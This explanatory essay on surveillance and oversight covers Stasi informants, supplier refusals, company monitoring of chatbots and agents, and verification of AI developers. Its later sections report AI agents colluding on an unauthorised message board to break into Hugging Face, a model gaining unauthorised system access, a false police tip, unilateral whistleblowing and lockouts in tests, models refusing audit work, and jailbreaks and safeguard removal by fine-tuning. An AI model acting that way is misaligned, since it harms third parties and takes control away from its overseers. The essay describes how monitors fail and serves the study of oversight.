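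Fear of arrest depends partly on how many other people take the same risk. If the police can arrest 500 people in an evening, someone in a crowd of 1,000 has a 50 percent chance of arrest, while someone in a crowd of 70,000 has a 0.7 percent chance. Automatic penalties could remove this safety in numbers if the state can identify everyone from their phones or faces.

Fear also depends on the watcher's reputation. On 13 November 1989 Mielke told the East German parliament that he loved all people. Stasi staff wrote dozens of letters of protest, including one complaint that he had exposed the ministry to ridicule. According to Süß, the speech destroyed what remained of the Stasi's power to frighten people.

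In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) measured the lasting effects of the Stasi's informants. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. A simple comparison of places with many and few informants could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more people where the population was already distrustful. Each Stasi district office recruited in its own way, but the districts could not make laws, so counties on either side of a border should have differed mainly in how closely the Stasi watched them. To exclude purely local reasons for recruiting, the economists used only the part of each county's informant density that they could predict from the rest of its district.

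They then looked at surveys of people who had lived in these counties in 1989. The table gives the estimated effect of increasing informant density by one standard deviation, which is just over a third of the average density.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Share who intended to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
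| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Share self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |

The loss of income is about what one would expect from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found that counties with more informants had fewer patents per inhabitant and larger population losses. The 2019 version focuses on other outcomes, so the finding on patents is less well supported.

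The border comparison is sensible, but it relies on small differences. The share of informants in the population differed by 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, and by 0.121 points between neighbours in the same district. Lichter and colleagues also found no sign in data from the 1920s and 1930s that the more heavily watched counties were already different, but with only 102 observations they could have missed modest differences.

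The size of the effects also depends on the method, so it is less certain than their direction. IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, a summary of the 2015 version, reports that turnout would have been 1.8 percentage points higher without any spying. The 2019 estimate for voting intentions implies an effect several times as large.

It is unclear whether sensors would have the same effect. Informants were friends and colleagues, so people who discovered them had good reason to trust others less. A camera gives people less reason to suspect their neighbours. AI personas are much more like informants and could do similar damage to trust.

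### When staff and suppliers refuse

The plan to break up the Leipzig demonstration failed partly because it needed officials willing to carry it out. In Dresden the security forces had become demoralised within days. Software that blocks accounts does not depend on morale, and will carry out an order until somebody cancels it.

People who do surveillance work sometimes refuse as well. In 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 said they would no longer take part in spying on Palestinians. In April 2025 Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, decided to resign after the agency agreed to share data with immigration officers. Neither protest stopped the work, and in August the IRS gave the immigration agency the addresses of about 47,000 people. A single resignation makes little difference if a successor can do the same job with a computer.

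Suppliers have more power because a state may depend on their technology. But after Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services, the Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether a supplier should have such power. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

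Amodei argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because the government can legally buy data about Americans and use AI to combine it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal. It objected to a private company deciding how the armed forces could use something they had bought. On this view, Congress and the courts should set the limits, and a commander should not have to worry that a supplier will object during an operation.

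Both sides had a point. The Pentagon's assurance did not clearly rule out the legal purchases that worried Amodei. But Anthropic is not elected, and a company's rules can change when its management changes or when it needs money.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

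OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement contained similar limits, and after criticism it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal drew attention to the issue and may have improved OpenAI's contract, but the military still had a supplier.

A model can also refuse a request, but its refusal is easier to get around than a person's. Rephrasing a request was enough to get Claude to help the Chinese police operation. A state with its own copy of a model can retrain it. In 2023 the computer scientist Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from an OpenAI model by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

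## Monitoring deployed AI models

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor what people ask for and what the model does, as well as train it to refuse bad requests. The Stasi had to recruit informants, steam open letters and plant bugs to get its material. An AI company receives every request in readable form, because the model could not answer it otherwise, so access to the material takes almost no labour.

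### What the company can see

The company sees the prompt (everything the user types or uploads) and the model's output. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company can read this even if the user sees only a summary. When a model uses tools, for example to search the web, run code or fill in a form, the company can log each action and its result. From account data, the company also has the user's email address, payment details, approximate location and earlier conversations.

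A model's maker knows less about people who use the model through somebody else's product than about its direct users. If a tutoring app passes on a pupil's question, the maker can read the question and knows who owns the app, but usually not who the pupil is. If the maker closes the app's account because of one pupil, all the other pupils lose access to the model through the app.

The company also sees only the conversation. A person who asks how long a poison takes to work may be writing a crime novel. They can say so, but the company cannot check.

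### From classifier to police report

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes a two-step process for biology. A fast classifier flags any conversation that touches on the subject, and a slower model then checks whether the answer could help someone make a weapon.

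In January 2026 Anthropic described a first stage that uses even less computation. A probe, which is a very small classifier, looks for suspicious patterns in the numbers Claude already computes while writing an answer. If the probe detects one, a stronger classifier reads both sides of the exchange. Together, the two classifiers added about 1 percent to the computation required and blocked about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

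These checks can stop an answer before the user sees it. Other checks run later and look for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. In 2025 Anthropic explained that it monitors Claude's use of computers by having Claude summarise each session and then summarise the summaries. This can reveal thousands of advertisement clicks from the same account, which suggest advertising fraud in a way that a single click would not.

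People then examine what is left. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to harm others, its software sends the conversation to "a small team" that can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. At that time it did not report people who might harm themselves, because it considered those conversations especially private. Milder measures include a warning or extra instructions that make the model more careful.

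Banks monitor payments in much the same way, but the law defines what they must report. US law requires AI companies to report child abuse material, but they have otherwise largely set their own reporting thresholds.

### Clio

A company may also want to know what people use its model for in general. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this and described it in December 2024. It works in four steps:

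1. Claude notes the topic, language and purpose of each conversation in a sample, leaving out names and other private details.
2. A program turns the notes into embeddings and groups the similar ones.
3. Claude writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. The program drops groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

An analyst using Clio might see that many people want help with a cover letter, but not what any of them wrote. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. It cost about $50 per 100,000 conversations, or about $500,000 for a billion.

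Clio has also helped to find misuse, including a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also revealed systematic false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers had flagged job seekers who uploaded their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics.

Clio limits what analysts see, but Claude still reads every conversation in the sample. Closing the spammers' accounts also required tracing a group back to the people in it. Because Clio drops small groups to protect privacy, it is badly suited to finding one person with a rare and dangerous plan and is closer to an opinion survey, like most of the work of China's *xinxiyuan*.

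*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses models to read real conversations for a different purpose, to find mistakes that nobody had thought to test for. The models look for these mistakes in how users respond. If a user objects that they never asked for a file to be deleted, for instance, the complaint points to the failure.

### How many reviewers a chatbot needs

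Suppose a company handles a billion conversations a day, its classifier flags 0.1 percent of them, and a person spends five minutes on each flag. The staffing formula used above for police work then gives about 19,000 full-time reviewers. The table shows what happens if a language model closes most of the flags first.

| Arrangement | Cases for people each day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People read every conversation | 1 billion | 19 million |
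| People read what the classifier flags | 1 million | 19,000 |
| A language model closes 90% of flags | 100,000 | 1,900 |
| A language model closes 99% of flags | 10,000 | 190 |
| The same, with two hours per case | 10,000 | 4,600 |

A company could hire 19,000 reviewers. Meta said in the early 2020s that about 15,000 people reviewed content for Facebook and Instagram. But 19,000 reviewers would cost about $1.5 billion a year at $50 an hour. If the average conversation is 2,000 tokens long, a cheap language model at $0.10 per million tokens could read all of the billion daily conversations for $73 million a year. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to let software close flags, and the number of people it needs depends mainly on how many flags it trusts the software to close.

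The assumption of 0.1 percent is realistic for some subjects. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that was 1.2 million people. If reviewers spent five minutes on each person, 3,250 reviewers would be needed for this subject alone.

Companies publish more about their actions than about their flags or staff. OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, about 415 a day. Anthropic's transparency page lists about 1.45 million closed accounts for the second half of that year, or about 7,900 a day. Spending five minutes on each closure would have required about 150 full-time staff. Users appealed about 52,000 of the closures, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700. The small number of appeals may mean most closures were right,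 or that people opened another account instead.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies also use their own models as agents to do long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. When they monitor these agents, they look more for harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take than for dishonest users.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company stopped relying on checks of single actions. During limited internal use of a model that could work for very long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their tests had not revealed, and they paused access. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something no one would have approved. The new monitor reads the whole sequence and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

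OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards. Letting users examine the alerts also reduces the need for reviewers, but a user who is waiting for a result has a reason to click "continue".

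By October 2026 OpenAI had four layers of software checking its models before cases reached human responders. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these layers as activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, as SecurityWeek reported in August.

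OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. Full coverage means that software has looked at every run, but it doesn't show how many a person has examined. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the version of the monitoring system that was running in July.

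If each of the four layers passes on 90 percent of the real cases it receives, only 66 percent reach a person. Early in 2026 Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged staged attacks, but not how many of those flags passed the later filters, so outsiders could not tell how well the whole system worked.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what the model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

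Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. At five minutes per transcript, about 480 people would have needed a year to read the 9.2 million.

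Five minutes would be far too short to review many agent logs. In the summer of 2026, the evaluation group METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May.

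Three people conducted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each one and about 41 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators instead used AI agents to read them, which cost about $400,000. They warned that their agents were often unreliable and may have made errors that nobody caught.

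In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave several models logs that people had already labelled. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5 percent of harmless logs, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80 percent of cases in which a model had hidden its abilities.

A 5 percent false-positive rate would be a serious problem for a large company. If the company ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 1,000 involved cheating, it would get about 1,000 correct flags and 50,000 false ones. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't seem good enough when catching nearly every case is very important.

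### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

The police learned of this on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that they were angry that nobody had told them for months.

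Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and similar cases. The company judged that the incidents had caused minimal harm, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic could have seen what Claude did in the Philadelphia test. But agents routinely submit forms on the web, so a monitor built to look for break-ins would probably not have reacted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. It reacts when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, but in this test Claude was supposed to be online.

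### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT account whose user, Jesse Van Rootselaar of the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, had described gun violence. Employees examined the conversations, and several urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities. The leaders considered doing so but decided that the account showed no "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police.

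Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a local school. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

In this case the software flagged the right account, and people reviewed it months before the attack. More reviewers or a better classifier would not have changed the outcome unless the company had also lowered its threshold for going to the police. OpenAI says its new policy would have led to a report to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Nobody can know whether a police visit would have prevented the attack.

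Closing the account achieved little, because Van Rootselaar had a second one. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it only after the police had named the attacker. Banning a user also reveals that the company has noticed them, and the company then cannot see what they do next unless it recognises them when they return.

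OpenAI had a reason for its high threshold, since people write violent stories, vent their anger and make bad jokes, and a police visit over one of these can be frightening. If reviewers wrongly judged only one in 100,000 of 800 million users to be dangerous, the police would receive 8,000 false reports. But the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge push companies towards reporting more. Victims' families filed seven in April 2026, and survivors filed another 30 in one week at the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

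### Where monitoring does not reach

A company cannot monitor an open-weight model that somebody runs on their own computer. Only the people and systems that such a model interacts with can detect what it does, for instance when a bank's fraud software stops a payment or a police website marks a tip as spam. If the model runs on a rented server, the server's owner could in principle watch it, but may have promised customers not to.

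Open-weight models also weaken the monitoring of other models. The people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch to open-weight models, and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence has said that some did. Fewer flags may therefore mean less misuse, or misuse that has moved elsewhere.

Hospitals, banks and law firms often want a zero data retention agreement, under which the AI company does not store prompts and outputs once the model has answered. A classifier can still check the traffic as it passes, and Anthropic has kept the classifier's results even for these customers. But no one can reread the text when a new kind of misuse is discovered. The Stasi had the same problem with the tapes it erased. Anthropic missed an incident and could later search 481 million transcripts for it only because it had kept them.

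Monitors may also share the faults of the models they watch. METR's investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That agent was also an OpenAI model. If an agent has persuaded itself that it has permission for something, a similar model may find the same argument convincing. The investigators added that they had no protection against possible deception by their AI readers.

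Using another company's model would only partly help, because different language models often make the same mistakes, as the false-alarm calculations showed. A probe may help more because it measures internal activity instead of reading what the agent has written. Models can also refuse to do the monitoring. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both refused to label the logs.

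### Private conversations

The obvious objection to this monitoring is that companies are using machines to read private conversations on a vast scale. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and crimes, sometimes before telling anyone else. The Stasi's Department M opened only some of the letters it handled, while a classifier can examine every message.

Monitoring can do some harm even if no person ever reads the messages. Someone who knows that software checks their messages may avoid asking about an abortion or a suicidal thought, much as the Wikipedia readers avoided some articles after the Snowden leaks.

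Records kept for one purpose can be used for others. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because The New York Times was suing the company over copyright. The general duty to preserve new conversations lasted until late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, though most of the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

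The software is also easy to repurpose. Changing a few sentences in a language model's instructions may be enough to make it search for plans to hold a demonstration instead of plans to build a bomb. A government that wanted to know who was organising a protest would not need to build a monitoring system if it could force an AI company to change the instructions of an existing one.

Companies reply that monitoring prevents serious harm and that human reviewers see very little of what the software scans. In September 2025 Altman wrote that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and that OpenAI was developing features to keep data private even from its own employees. He made an exception for serious misuse, which automated systems would look for. The gravest risks, such as threats to life, plans to harm others and large cyberattacks,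 might be referred to human reviewers.

Unlike a postal worker delivering a letter, a chatbot has to read a message to answer it, but it doesn't have to store the message or judge the person who wrote it. The comparison with doctors supports a narrow exception at most. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), many US states have required or allowed therapists to warn someone a patient seriously threatens, but they do not require therapists to search all their patients' records for signs of danger.

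The companies' reply is most convincing for checks that look for a few serious dangers and keep no record of harmless conversations. It is weaker where a company stores everything for months or adds categories to what it checks for, since users have few ways to find out.

### Models that report their users

A model might also contact the authorities by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes tests for this before the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The researchers gave Claude access to tools such as email, told it to act boldly and let it find evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. Claude frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of computer systems or writing to journalists and the police. In one test, the researchers made up evidence of fraud in a drug trial, and Claude reported it to the US regulator.

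These were artificial situations with unusual instructions. A commentator for O'Reilly knew of no case outside research, but noted that other researchers had produced the same behaviour in Claude and in other companies' models. Anthropic, quoted by BGR, warned that Claude could make a mistake if users gave it incomplete or misleading information, and recommended caution with such instructions. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company told the model to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out for now. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for or decline to continue.

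Under this rule, conversations can still reach the police through the company's own monitoring. The difference is small for the user, because they confided in something that seemed to be on their side and somebody else read what they said.

A state could find chatbots very useful as informants. Millions of people already confide in chatbots, which can ask follow-up questions and do not need to be recruited or managed by a case officer. Software that applies the same rule to every conversation also would not omit a remark to protect a friend, as a human informant could.

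Automatic reporting would also produce false tips. The false tip in Philadelphia did no harm because it ended up among the spam. If one in ten million conversations led to a mistaken report, the police would receive 100 such reports a day from a billion daily conversations. Investigating them at two hours each would take about 46 full-time officers.

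## Monitoring AI developers

Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so monitoring them means watching far fewer people than the Stasi did. If these companies together employ 30,000 people on AI, a staff of about 170 could watch them at the Stasi's ratio of one full-time employee for about every 175 inhabitants.

A recent investigation suggests that a staff of this size could do a great deal. Between August and October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. Ten teams of that size at each of six companies would total 150 people.

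Labour is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on monitoring AI developers. Access is harder to get, because a company's offices and computers are private property and its training methods are trade secrets. Expertise is also scarce. Someone who has never trained a large model may not notice that a safety test was too easy, and people who have trained one can usually earn more at AI companies than as monitors. An outsider who finds a problem needs legal power to do more than publish it.

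### What outsiders could watch

| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Where a company does its computing, and roughly how much | What the computing is for |
| Training runs | The size of a new model, its data and the methods used | What the model will do once it is in use |
| Safety tests | Dangerous abilities and some kinds of misbehaviour | Behaviour that a model hides when it recognises a test |
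| Internal decisions | Who knew about a risk, and why the company went ahead | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Staff messages | Doubts that never reached a formal report | Anything that staff say aloud |

A large data centre is hard to hide. One with 100,000 AI chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, draws 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 125,000 American homes. But its electricity use looks much the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

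Safety tests provide more information about the model itself, but until recently outside testers often received only the finished version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and many risks depend on how well the company supervises the model. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

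Outsiders can detect some failures only from the record of a decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, they would have needed to know that OpenAI's leaders had decided against contacting the authorities.

Staff messages might reveal the most. If 30,000 employees each wrote 5,000 words a day, a language model could read everything for $20 to $200 a day at the prices used earlier. But this would be much like the Stasi's surveillance of letters. Employees would also stop writing down their doubts, which an inspector would most want to see.

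### Checking how chips are used

Inspectors can learn something from a company's chips without reading its secrets. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to show that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
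2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how those weights came about.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large run.

An inspector who finds a snapshot can ask for the record of the training run, repeat a few randomly chosen parts of it and check that the results match. To keep the developer's model secret, the chip can save the snapshot as a hash, like the codes that identify known abuse images, and the inspector can repeat the training on a computer that both sides trust. Shavit's system also does not cover consumer devices.

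Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a country has a million AI chips and a secret run uses 10,000 of them, a randomly chosen chip has a 1 percent chance of having taken part. The chance of finding the run with a sample of n chips is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 95 percent for 300 chips. A secret police force cannot economise in this way, because finding one dissident does not reveal all the others. A single chip with an unexplained snapshot is enough to expose a whole training run.

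Forged records were one unsolved problem. The same training run gives slightly different numbers on different chips, so an inspector has to tolerate small differences, and a developer might hide a forgery among them. Since 2023, companies have also come to do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model spends a lot of its time producing text, just as it does when it serves customers. This makes it harder to tell from the outside whether chips are training a model or serving customers.

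Later designs depend less on any one check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The technical methods include:

- network taps, which measure the traffic between chips. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips that answer separate questions.
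- re-running part of the recorded work, to check that the chips did what the company said.
- analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use and can show that chips were busy when the records say they were idle.

If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch 98 percent of violations. But a government that controls the building, the guards and the staff might defeat several layers at once. Engineers have not yet built or seriously tested many of the devices.

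*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes three things inspectors might want to establish: where the chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether the results of a safety test are authentic. Test results need authenticating because a company could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one.

Checking a chip's location is probably the easiest. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of checking their location. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the November 2026 essay in which Amodei supports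 this bill and two others.

All these methods need few inspectors but a great deal of prior agreement. Rival companies or governments would have to let outsiders attach devices to their most valuable computers. Some rules also cover things that inspectors cannot learn from the chips, such as who used a model and for what purpose.

### AI inspectors

Suppose the law makes companies wait 60 days before they use a new model to help build the next one. An inspector could check this by reading a company's logs, but the logs would also reveal its research plans. An AI model could instead read the logs and report to the inspector only whether the company followed the rule.

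It might work like this:

1. The company and the inspector agree on a model, its instructions, a question and the possible answers, such as "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".
2. They load the model and the company's records onto a sealed computer with no connection to the outside.
3. The model reads the records and chooses an answer.
4. The computer releases the answer and erases everything else.

This limits how much can leak, because one of three possible answers carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, while a one-page report could carry thousands. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), proposes using models in this way as a go-between for parties who do not want to show each other their data. Cryptography can already do this for simple calculations, such as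 finding which of two people is richer, but not for questions that require understanding thousands of messages.

The two sides first have to agree on a model that both trust. If the company supplies it, the company may have trained it to overlook certain things. If a government supplies it, the government may have trained it to leak secrets, and a thousand yes-or-no answers could carry a thousand bits. METR's work at Anthropic raised a mild version of this problem. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. An investigator who uses a company's own model to analyse its data has to assume that the model won't misreport the data in the company's favour.

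The company also controls what the model reads. It could leave out records or insert an instruction to answer "yes". Chip monitoring could help detect omissions. If the sensors show that 20,000 chips were busy in March and the logs account for only 15,000, some records are missing. The company could also hand over hashes of its logs every day, which would prevent it from rewriting them later, but not from writing false logs in the first place.

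The sealed computer can fail as well. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's secure processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a company has if it keeps the machine in its own building.

An AI inspector can be wrong even if the model is honest and the computer is secure. The best models that Hall and Thompson tested as auditors missed about a fifth of the cases in which another model had hidden its abilities, and no human can check an inspector's answer without reading the secrets. The two sides could test the inspector beforehand on artificial logs with planted violations, but a company that took part would also learn which violations the inspector misses. For now, AI inspectors are better suited to helping human inspectors decide where to look than to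 replacing them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The other way to protect secrets is to share them only with a few people who promise confidentiality. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

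Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for other companies. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The company said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic.

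The first results came out on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Few outsiders could have made such an estimate, because it drew on internal figures METR had seen on computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

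Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the information could help other companies speed up their own work. The concern is sensible, since publishing the fastest research methods would make the problem worse, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement.

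METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and the research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its November review suggests that its staff can still reach unwelcome conclusions. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's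 access whenever it likes. Even after a good report, Anthropic keeps this power, which a bank does not have over its government supervisor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves".

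The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they agreed on these:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff that watches over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
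| Minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. It will also choose its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticise a client.

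### Proposed and existing laws

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

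Anthropic is testing parts of this plan on itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using certain new models for research on improving later ones, and that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a close race also makes a voluntary rule fragile, because a company that waits alone loses part of its lead, and one that pretends to wait gains an advantage unless somebody can read its logs.

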